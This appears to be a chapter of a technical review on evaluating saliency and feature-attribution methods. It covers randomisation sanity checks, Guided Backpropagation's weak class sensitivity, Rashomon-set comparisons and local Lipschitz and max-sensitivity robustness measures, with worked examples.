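Each filter wᵢ responds to an image patch y if wᵢ·y is positive, and a weight Vᵢ connects that response to the class score. The patch's share of the gradient is the sum of Vᵢwᵢ over the filters that respond. In a random network, the weights Vᵢ are positive as often as negative, so the terms point in all directions and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation drops every term in which Vᵢ is negative, leaving a sum of responding filters with positive weights. These filters all point at least slightly in the direction of y, since they respond to it, and their other components cancel on average, so the sum points roughly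 along y. Combining the results for every patch gives a copy of the image.

The result no longer depends on the class. A different random draw of V, or a different row of V for another class, selects other filters, but their average still points along y. Larger patches require more filters, which is why small filters matter. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues derive a bound on the order of a thousand filters for an error below 0.1.

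They extend the argument to deeper random networks. The theorem does not apply directly to trained filters, which are not independent random draws, but the experiments suggest similar behaviour. Using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and a photograph of a tabby cat, they explained the network's scores for the top class and several randomly chosen classes. The gradient changed greatly between classes, but the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost identical.

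If dropping negative entries at the ReLUs causes the failure, Guided Backpropagation should behave normally in a network without ReLUs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three networks that locate objects in photographs, including EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs. On that network Guided Backpropagation reduces to the gradient, and its maps turned to noise when the weights were randomized. The researchers scored how much the maps changed out of 7, and both Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients received 7. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, Guided Backpropagation received 1 and Integrated Gradients received 5.

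Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the model than on the explanation method. Visual judgements of 15 detections are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and part of the high similarity on Faster R-CNN came from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the randomised maps. But the EfficientDet-D0 result fits the theory well. It also means that the failure of Guided Backpropagation is specific to networks with ReLUs.

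### Why other methods ignore the upper layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that, like Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), replace the derivative with their own backward rules. They found the same weakness in all of them except DeepLIFT. The methods that failed included Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution, Excitation Backpropagation and the common variants of LRP. They used 200 images and ran the tests on VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network.

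Several of these methods share the z⁺ rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Applying the rule to one layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries. Applying it layer by layer multiplies many such matrices together, and Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the product approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix sends every vector to the same line, so the starting vector can only affect the scale and sign of the result.

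Suppose two classes start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After one layer the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the angle between them has shrunk from 90° to 37°. After four layers they are (41, 40) and (40, 41), only 1.4° apart. When rescaled for display they look the same, even though the two starting vectors had no overlap at the top of the network.

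Sixt and colleagues used the LRP variant that applies the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph containing a cat and a dog. After both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 distance between them was 0.000371, so the explanation for the cat was almost identical to the explanation for the dog.

Negative relevance can prevent this convergence. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix at each layer, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. The simplest LRP rule also keeps negative contributions. In ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, so it doesn't converge either. Some LRP rules therefore pass this test and others fail it, so a verdict on LRP means little without knowing which rule was used.

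*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) agrees with earlier work that randomising the weights can leave these maps nearly identical, but it interprets the maps differently. It proposes that they show the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. It also points out that people have used such maps to find spurious correlations. This is compatible with the earlier theories, since a method that ignores the top layers can still depend on features that the lower layers extract.

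### What randomising the top leaves intact

The cascade assumes that a good explanation should look completely different once the top layers are random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, because the lower layers are still trained and still determine much of what the output depends on.

If a model's lower layers ignore a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it. A faithful explanation should therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised, which makes the two maps more similar. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upwards and found that uniform areas, such as the surface of a lake, stayed irrelevant, while faces, hats and the outline of a fish remained prominent.

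Strong activations also tend to remain influential after randomization. Suppose one group of neurons in the last trained layer has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the layer above gets random weights. Both groups' contributions to the next neuron are then random, but the strong group's contribution tends to be larger in magnitude. According to a theorem in the paper, if the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

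Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. A map that changed completely would therefore have been wrong.

These arguments are convincing for partial randomisation, but they don't apply to a fully random network, which has no trained lower layers. The X-ray example and Nie and colleagues' theorem both concern fully random networks. The arguments therefore weaken the evidence from the first steps of the cascade, but not the strongest evidence against Guided Backpropagation.

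Randomising from the bottom up avoids part of the problem, since changing the first layer affects every layer above it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared the bottom-up and top-down orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomised. But similarity between the explanations dropped faster from the bottom up, and the methods differed less. Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ variant of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, changed noticeably. The ranking of the methods stayed about the same.

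### Noise that looks like sensitivity

As with the pure-noise explainer, a low similarity score may only mean that a method's maps are noisy. To calibrate their four similarity measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with pictures of random Gaussian noise. All four measures gave values within 0.002 of zero, about the same as for two unrelated noise pictures.

Binder and colleagues prove that the measures themselves favour noise. SSIM's numerator contains the covariance between the two maps, so the expected score is lowest when the maps are unrelated, unless they tend to vary in opposite directions. The same holds for rank correlation. Squared distance has an equivalent problem. After suitable scaling, two unrelated maps with means near zero have an average squared distance of 2, and the gradient's results were close to 2.

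The gradient has a noise floor of zero, but it is noisy in another way. In deep ReLU networks, it can differ greatly between almost identical inputs, which researchers call gradient shattering. The map for a single photograph then contains a lot of detail that disappears when the weights change, even though this detail is not informative about the model in general.

Hedström and colleagues' first fix, Smooth MPRT (sMPRT), averages this detail away. For every method, the evaluator averages the explanations over N noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, once for the original network and once for the randomised one, and then compares the two averages in the usual way. The results stabilise at about N = 50.

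With this change, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked less sensitive, and Guided Backpropagation's scores barely moved. This is consistent with the noise argument, but the effect was small. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main reason gradient methods do better, averaging should have closed more of the gap. The drawbacks of averaging are that it takes more computation and that someone who uses plain gradients will see the noisy maps, not the averaged ones.

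Random weights can also make the network's output fluctuate more sharply. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity for Integrated Gradients on Inception rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million partway through the cascade. They suggest that these fluctuations make the method's sampled average of gradients inaccurate. Softplus and LogSumExp, which are smooth versions of ReLU and the maximum, reduced infidelity considerably. BERT's infidelity stayed low throughout. Infidelity is a squared error, so larger outputs would also raise it, and the fluctuations may not account for the whole increase. Still, some of the change that the test measures may occur because the randomised network is hard to explain accurately.

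### Rankings and faithfulness

Evaluators often use the test to rank methods, assuming that the faster the similarity falls, the better the method. Binder and colleagues compared such rankings with those from a deletion test on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images. They replaced each map's 30 highest-ranked patches, one by one, with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the deletion test, but Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

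The deletion test has faults too, as Binder and colleagues admit, because patched images are also partly implausible. Its results may not conflict with those of the randomisation test, so they do not show that the randomisation test is wrong. Many ImageNet photographs have one prominent object, so blurring the most detailed patches will probably lower the class score whether or not the map depends on the class. A method could do well on deletion by finding the object and still be unable to distinguish the reasons for "cat" from the reasons for "dog".

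Hedström and colleagues' second repair, Efficient MPRT or eMPRT, stops comparing maps with each other. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, 100 in their experiments, and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network:

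eMPRT = (ξ(randomised) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

For example, with four bins, a map whose scores are split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.94. If the randomised network's map is split evenly, its entropy is 1.39 and the result is 0.47. This assumes that a randomised network should have a less orderly explanation. A method that outputs pure noise no longer gets a perfect result, because the entropy of its maps is about the same before and after randomisation.

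The new measure changed the ranking of the methods considerably. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on all four combinations of network and data set. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked below them, though only by small margins.

eMPRT can also miss changes in an explanation, because entropy depends on how the scores are distributed, not on which pixels have them. If randomising the network only moved the high scores to a different part of the image, eMPRT would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. A good result shows that the map became less orderly, which differs from sensitivity as the original test defines it.

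Hedström and colleagues evaluated the tests themselves, scoring each on whether its results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Across 16 combinations of task and explanation methods, eMPRT had the highest average score in nine, sMPRT in seven and the original test in none. But the averages ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74, and many of the differences were within the spread between runs.

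### What a pass and a fail license

Binder and colleagues don't dispute that explanations should change with the parameters, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested passes by that standard, including Guided Backpropagation, because all the maps changed to some degree. The 2018 description of Guided Backpropagation as invariant was therefore too strong. The finding that it responds unusually little in ReLU networks has held up much better, since it has been independently replicated and a theory explains it. Sarpong and Commey still use the method as their example of a sanity-check failure in 2026.

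A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, and "some change" is a very low one. An explanation that barely changes when every weight is random would pass, but it would be useless for finding a fault in one layer. It seems better to ask whether the change is large enough for the intended use, and to measure it with signs kept, noise averaged out and the whole network randomised.

A pass means only that the parameters influence the explanation. The explainer that computes the gradient and then swaps its scores would pass, and so would many other methods that give wrong explanations. A pass also doesn't show that a method can distinguish two trained models. Binder and colleagues note that no one deploys a network with random upper layers, and a method might respond when all the weights are destroyed but miss the smaller differences between last month's model and this month's.

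A failure is more informative than a pass because the change to the model is so large. Before relying on a failure, an evaluator should check that the model's output changed, that the display didn't discard the signs of the attributions, and that the result comes from the same architecture as the model in use. If the method still fails after these checks, it shouldn't be used to debug the randomised layers or to explain why the model chose one class over another. It may still help with tasks that don't depend on those layers, such as seeing which parts of an image the early layers respond to. Adebayo and colleagues described their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

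## Sensitivity to the training labels and the task

The label randomisation test measures how much an explanation depends on the labels a model learned from. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it alongside the parameter randomisation test. The evaluator shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2, and trains a second network of the same architecture on the shuffled labels. These labels follow no rule, so the network can only fit them by memorising individual pictures. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it reproduced more than 95% of the training labels, and its accuracy on new pictures was then no better than guessing. They produced explanation maps of the same test pictures for this network and for a normally trained one, and compared them.

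They motivate the test with a thought experiment about CT scans. Suppose somebody assigns diagnoses to the scans at random and trains a network on them. If the explanations were the same as for a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they could not have explained anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM's maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, mainly the signs changed. The shape of the digit stayed visible, as one would expect from methods that multiply by the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts both of these methods as failures, together with Guided Backpropagation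 and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues were more cautious about Integrated Gradients and gradient times input and warned only against judging their maps by eye.

The test is slow to run on larger problems. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, calls it extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to memorise shuffled labels and needs its own training settings to do it. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists a variant by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues that shuffles only some of the labels.

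### Do the two networks compute differently?

The test relies on two premises:

1. A network trained on true labels and a network trained on shuffled labels compute their outputs differently.
2. A faithful explanation shows how a network computes its output.

If both are true, faithful explanations of the two networks should differ.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues against randomisation tests in general, on the grounds that randomisation may not change a model's workings enough that its explanations should change too. Shuffling the labels does at least make the outputs very different. The normally trained networks classified about 99% of MNIST test digits correctly, while those trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

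Image networks trained on random labels can still learn much the same first layer as those trained on true labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved, for idealised Gaussian inputs, that training on random labels makes the directions in which the first-layer filters vary line up with the directions in which the data vary. They found the same alignment in experiments on real photographs, with both random and true labels. Their intuition is that a patch of 3 × 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about the label, so the labels have little effect on what the first layer learns. What that layer learns is also useful, since a network that had memorised random labels for 20,000 pictures often learned true labels for other pictures faster than a fresh network did. The later layers specialise in the labels they were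 trained on, and in some set-ups this slowed the new training.

So the first premise holds mostly for the upper layers. As with partly randomised weights, similar maps may correctly reflect the lower layers, which is a partial defence of Guided Backpropagation.

A pass also needs checking against how much attributions vary between networks with different starting weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks of nearly equal accuracy on images they classified the same way, and found that networks with different starting weights often had markedly different attributions.

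### When one object fills the image

The second premise is true of a complete explanation, but an attribution gives only one score per feature, and very different computations can produce the same scores.

MNIST is the extreme case, because each picture contains only a digit. A network trained on the correct labels uses the strokes to classify the digit, while a network trained on shuffled labels uses them to match the picture to similar training pictures. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first two are the digit, and the first network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ while the second computes 2x₁ − 2x₂. Gradient times input gives (2, 2, 0, 0) for the first network and (2, −2, 0, 0) for the second. Explanations of the two networks should match if they are meant to show only which pixels contributed, but differ if they are meant to show whether each pixel raised or lowered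 the output.

Different kinds of explanation need not look alike on MNIST, because blank pixels can also affect the answer. The empty middle of a 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8, and the gradient there can be large, since ink in the middle would change the answer. Two networks can use the same strokes and respond differently to the space around them. A map of contributions relative to a black image should still highlight the same region.

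The CT scans have the same weakness. A network that had to memorise random diagnoses would use whatever distinguishes one scan from another, including a tumour. Maps for this network and for one trained on the real diagnoses might therefore both correctly highlight the tumour.

Some descriptions of the test require more than that the explanations differ. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a network trained on random labels should have uninformative explanations. According to *Unifying VXAI*, explanations should highlight meaningful structure instead of artefacts of memorisation. These requirements seem wrong as criteria for faithfulness, because if a network has memorised its training pictures by their odd details, a faithful explanation highlights those details.

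### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the point about MNIST into a general criticism. They focus on replacing a trained network with a random one, but the argument applies equally to shuffled labels. The task, meaning the joint distribution of pictures and labels, determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the evaluator explains. If every picture has one centred object, as they suspect is often true of ImageNet, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. In that case, the evaluator can learn nothing about the explanation method from similar maps.

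In the language of causal inference, the task confounds the effect of the model on the map. The standard remedy is to compute the effect separately for each task and average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map of picture x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test is the special case where the sum includes only natural tasks.

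To apply this, Yona and Greenfeld invented tasks for which they knew what a correct map should look like:

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability ½, and the network had to detect the deletion. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation's maps for this network differed clearly from its maps for a random one.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a hollow circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.
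- For photographs, they combined two small ImageNet pictures in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from one group of five classes determined the label. After training, the network had positive saliency only on the relevant picture, while a random network and a pretrained network without the extra training had it on both.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed in every case, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer one over the other.

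Their condition on the average change is easy to meet, however. Suppose the digit is intact and the ordinary task and the half-deletion task are equally common. All the pictures in the ordinary task are intact, but only half of those in the half-deletion task are, so the tasks have weights of ⅔ and ⅓. If a method's map doesn't change in the ordinary task and changes by d in the other, the average is d/3, and the method passes. Only a method that hardly ever responds to the model would fail. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the condition may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

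Their maps are also compatible with the claim that Guided Backpropagation barely distinguishes between classes within one ReLU network. In the composite images, a trained network can learn to suppress the baboon in its lower layers because the baboon is irrelevant to every class. Guided Backpropagation could show this suppression and still be unable to separate the reasons for "espresso" from the reasons for "banana".

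In an earlier experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) measured the contrast between networks over many images. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. To check that the two networks relied on different things, they tested both without the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%.

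Their model contrast score is the average attribution inside the object's outline for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. Grad-CAM did best among the saliency methods, just behind TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog" instead of pixels. In a finer version, they varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog during training. The more classes had one, the less useful a dog was for identifying the scene. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this decline closely, while Guided Backpropagation's barely changed and its maps showed the dog's edges throughout.

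The plain gradient also had a low contrast score, although it passes the label randomisation test. The results may differ because Yang and Kim reward a change only if importance moves towards the object, and a noisy map can change everywhere without doing that. Smoothing the gradient improved its score, which fits this explanation. A pair of networks with known and different targets seems more useful for choosing between methods than a network that has memorised noise, because the evaluator knows which way the explanation should change.

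### Should equally accurate models have different explanations?

The networks so far had different tasks, or one of them couldn't perform its task at all. A lender is more likely to choose between several models that perform the same task about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a *Rashomon set*, meaning all the models whose error is within some tolerance of the best one found.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, want these models to have similar explanations, as long as they are right. They divide the data into parts and train several networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compare the explanation from a network that trained on it with the explanation from one that didn't. When both networks classify the image correctly, the distance between the explanations should be small, and the score is

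MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance).

When only one network is correct, the distance should be large. A second score, ReCo, measures how well a threshold on the distance separates these cases from the others. The constant explainer would have a perfect MeGe of 1, but no threshold could separate its distances, which are all zero.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, start from the opposite concern. If two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, one of them might rely on a protected attribute, and explanations should reveal this. They call this principle model relativism. If the mechanisms are the same, the explanations should be too.

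The two groups disagree about what an explanation is for. If two networks recognise pandas correctly, one by the eyes and one by the ears, their faithful maps will differ, and MeGe penalises that difference. Fel and colleagues accept this because they are judging the network together with its explanations. They don't think anyone should trust an explanation of a network that guesses, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful. Model relativism is the better requirement for an auditor or a rejected applicant, who needs to know about the model that made the decision. Agreement across models matters more to someone who wants to learn about pandas.

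Model relativism is hard to apply without saying what counts as a different mechanism. Rawal and colleagues also require explanations to ignore how a model behaves on inputs unlike the data. The two requirements conflict for the earlier models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, which have different weights but agree on all their data. AXE, the evaluation method that Rawal and colleagues propose, checks how well a model's prediction can be recovered from the top-ranked features alone, using the predictions for the most similar records. Because AXE uses only predictions on the data set, it is protected against a known trick, in which a discriminatory model makes predictions that look fair on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use (SHAP is a widely used family of Shapley-value estimators). They report that AXE detected the trick every time. For the same reason, though, AXE can't distinguish two models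 that always agree on the data set.

### How often the explanations differ

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten best models on each of 81 data sets, with accuracies within 3% of one another, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. Some features ranked very differently across models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a single-author preprint, compared pairs of models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed strongly, and most disagreement was between types, such as decision trees and linear models.

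The preprint defines a prediction as a yes or a no, so models that "predict the same" may still compute quite different scores. A faithful method should then produce explanations that disagree to some extent. For example, if the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree model can represent the product, while a linear model can only add the two. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that the results depend on how the models were tuned and which similarity measure was used.

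Counting disagreements doesn't reveal whether the models really differ in the way their explanations suggest. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tried to check this. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering. When nobody knows the correct output of a program, testers check relations that should hold between several outputs. Two of the five relations in the study compare models:

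- *Cross-model sensitivity*: if two models have the same top-ranked feature, changing that feature should move both predictions in the same direction.
- *Explanation divergence*: if two models have different top-ranked features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.

"Sensitivity" here means the model's response to a feature, not the explanation's response to a new model.

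Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two tabular data sets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models that predict house values from 8 features (California Housing) and 27 that predict a quality score from 11 chemical features (Wine Quality). They explained 50 test inputs with both SHAP and LIME. The violation rates in the table cover only the pairs to which each relation applies.

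| Data set and method | Pairs with the same top feature | Cross-model sensitivity violated | Pairs with different top features | Explanation divergence violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, SHAP | 90% | 1% | 10% | 76% |
| California Housing, LIME | 97% | 2% | 3% | 72% |
| Wine Quality, SHAP | 88% | 14% | 12% | 66% |
| Wine Quality, LIME | 100% | 14% | Under 1% | Too few pairs |

The models usually responded in the same direction when their explanations agreed, but they mostly did not differ as the explanations implied when the explanations disagreed. The divergence relation requires two conditions to hold, one per model, so if each held independently with a 50% chance, the violation rate would be 75%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explanation method.

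That conclusion may be too strong, because correct explanations can violate the relation. Suppose four features are almost always equal, so that two models computing 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ and 4x₁ + 5x₂ make nearly the same predictions. The gradient correctly ranks x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. But the second model is more sensitive to x₁ than the first is, by 4 to 3, so the pair violates the relation. Elsewhere the paper states the condition differently, requiring each model to respond more to its own top feature than to the other model's, and this pair would satisfy that version. SHAP also estimates contributions, not the local responses that the relation tests.

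The models were probably quite similar, which may be why so few pairs had different top features. All 16 on California Housing were boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, and Thackshanaramana found strong agreement within a model type.

LIME gave almost every model the same top feature. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really does dominate or LIME's linear fit smooths over differences that SHAP detects. They also shifted each feature in turn and correlated the size of the model's response with the feature's score. LIME did slightly better on this test, with an average correlation of 0.71 against SHAP's 0.63 on California Housing and 0.31 against 0.29 on Wine Quality. But LIME fits its scores to the model's responses to altered inputs, so a test that alters inputs probably favours LIME.

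## Robustness to small changes in the input and in the method's settings

A robustness test can either change the input slightly or keep the input fixed and change one of the method's settings, such as LIME's random seed.

### Three measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant near that point. They measure this with the *local Lipschitz estimate*:

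L(x) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all y within a distance ε of x

The ratio is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, both measured as L2 distances. An estimate of 40 means that some small change in the input moves the explanation 40 times as far. The estimate is named after Lipschitz continuity, a condition in calculus that limits how fast a function can change. The usual condition covers the whole input space, but the estimate covers only the neighbourhood of x, because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations.

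Finding the maximum is hard because LIME and SHAP don't provide derivatives, and every new y requires a full run of the explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next y. They set ε to 0.1 and allow 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Small steps are meaningless when the features are categories, so in that case they restrict y to test-set records within ε of x. This version is easy to compute but weaker, since a record may have few neighbours.

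Yeh and colleagues don't divide by the distance between the inputs. Their max-sensitivity is

S_max(x) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y within a distance r of x.

To estimate maximum sensitivity, they draw 50 random points whose features each differ from those of x by at most 0.1, rescale every explanation to length 1, and record the largest distance from the explanation of x. They report the average of this largest distance over 50 inputs. An early version of their paper, *How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?*, also defines *average sensitivity*, which uses the average distance over random points instead of the maximum, because a single point can make the maximum large even if the explanation is stable almost everywhere else. The maximum matters more to someone who fears manipulation, and the average to someone who expects only ordinary noise.

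The rescaling matters when comparing methods because L2 distance depends on the scale of the scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a formula without rescaling, so a difference between two methods may partly reflect the units of their scores.

### The Lipschitz bound and ReLU networks

The two maxima are related. Let L be the local Lipschitz value at x for radius r, with both measures using the same distance between inputs. By definition, every y within r of x satisfies

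‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ ≤ L · ‖y − x‖ ≤ L · r.

This includes the y for which the explanation changes most, so max-sensitivity is at most r times L. Average sensitivity can't exceed the maximum, so the same bound applies to it.

The bound may be useless for a ReLU network. For example, f = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) has gradient (1, 0) when x₂ < 1 and (1, 2) when x₂ > 1. Suppose the noise affects only x₂ and is uniform on [−r, r], with r = 0.1.

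| x₂ | Local Lipschitz value L | Bound r · L | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.99 |

When x₂ = 0.85, the noise is too small to push the input past the kink at x₂ = 1, so the gradient doesn't change. When x₂ = 0.95, the kink is only 0.05 away, and crossing it changes the gradient by 2, so L = 2/0.05 = 40. A quarter of the noise values push the input across the kink, so the average change in the gradient is 0.5. As x₂ gets closer to 1, the gradient still changes by 2 but over a shorter distance, so L grows without limit.

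Gradients of larger ReLU networks behave the same way because they are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the boundaries. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, which is why Yeh and colleagues consider it more robust to estimate. The problem disappears if the network uses softplus, log(1 + eᵛ), instead of ReLU. The slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most ¼, so L in the example would be at most 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

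The output barely changes when the score jumps. As x₂ goes from 0.999 to 1.001, the output rises by 0.002, but the score of x₂ goes from 0 (irrelevant) to 2, the highest of any feature.

### The experiments that raised the concern

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on two classifiers that use only two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard tabular data sets. When they searched the Boston housing data, they found records that were extremely close but had clearly different explanations.

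They also compared seven methods on an MNIST classifier. They added random noise to a digit three times. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably. Those from LIME and occlusion changed most. On images, LIME scores whole patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and keeps only a few of them, which makes its maps especially easy to disturb.

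One experiment with a ResNet trained on ImageNet searched for the nearby image that changed the gradient map most. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the original and changed images looked almost the same, and the model's probability for that breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the maps were very different. The search was so slow on large images that the experiment covered only a few photographs.

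Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, are less stable than gradient-based methods. This is plausible, but LIME's noise floor may explain part of the gap, because a Lipschitz estimate divides that noise by a small distance. For the pure-noise explainer, whose floor is 1.77, the ratio would average about 18 for a point 0.1 away from x and about 1,800 for a point 0.001 away. Taking the maximum over many points raises the figure further. The comparison does not include reruns of LIME on the unchanged input, which would have shown how much of its instability came from changes in the input.

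Yeh and colleagues found that random noise alone caused large changes in explanations. On ImageNet, the average max-sensitivity was 1.16 for gradient times input and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. These explanations have length 1, so a distance of 1.16 corresponds to an angle of about 71° between the two maps. Unrelated maps would be about 90° apart, a distance of 1.41.

According to Yeh and colleagues, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) found pairs of images that people can't tell apart, where the model's outputs were similar but the gradient explanations were very different.

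The early version of Yeh and colleagues' paper includes a short proof that such pairs must exist whenever explanations are much less stable than outputs. Let S be the largest change in the explanation near x, and P the largest change in the output. At the point where the explanation changes by S, the output changes by at most P, so the explanation changes at least S/P times as much as the output. Yeh and colleagues measured both as relative changes for a small MNIST network and found that S was 3 to 14 times P, depending on the radius.

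*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to curvature. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) cite it in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* for the claim that the output of standard deep networks curves more than it needs to as the input varies, so tiny changes in the input produce large changes in the gradient.

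Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, so it can be large even where the output hardly moves. Consider f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(100x₁). The sine term changes the output by at most 0.01, but the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + cos(100x₁), which varies between 0 and 2. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first. At x₁ = 0.0314 it is (0, 1), so x₂ ranks first, although the output has risen by only 0.0314. The curvature of this function reaches 100, so the Lipschitz bound on the gradient's change is 0.0314 × 100 = 3.14, compared with an actual change of 2. Standard training doesn't remove such ripples because, as Myana and colleagues note, its objectives don't regularise the gradient with respect to the input.

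*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) studies a different change, in which the same constant is added to every input and the model is adjusted so that its outputs stay the same. This is like switching from Celsius to kelvin and correcting the formula that uses the temperature.

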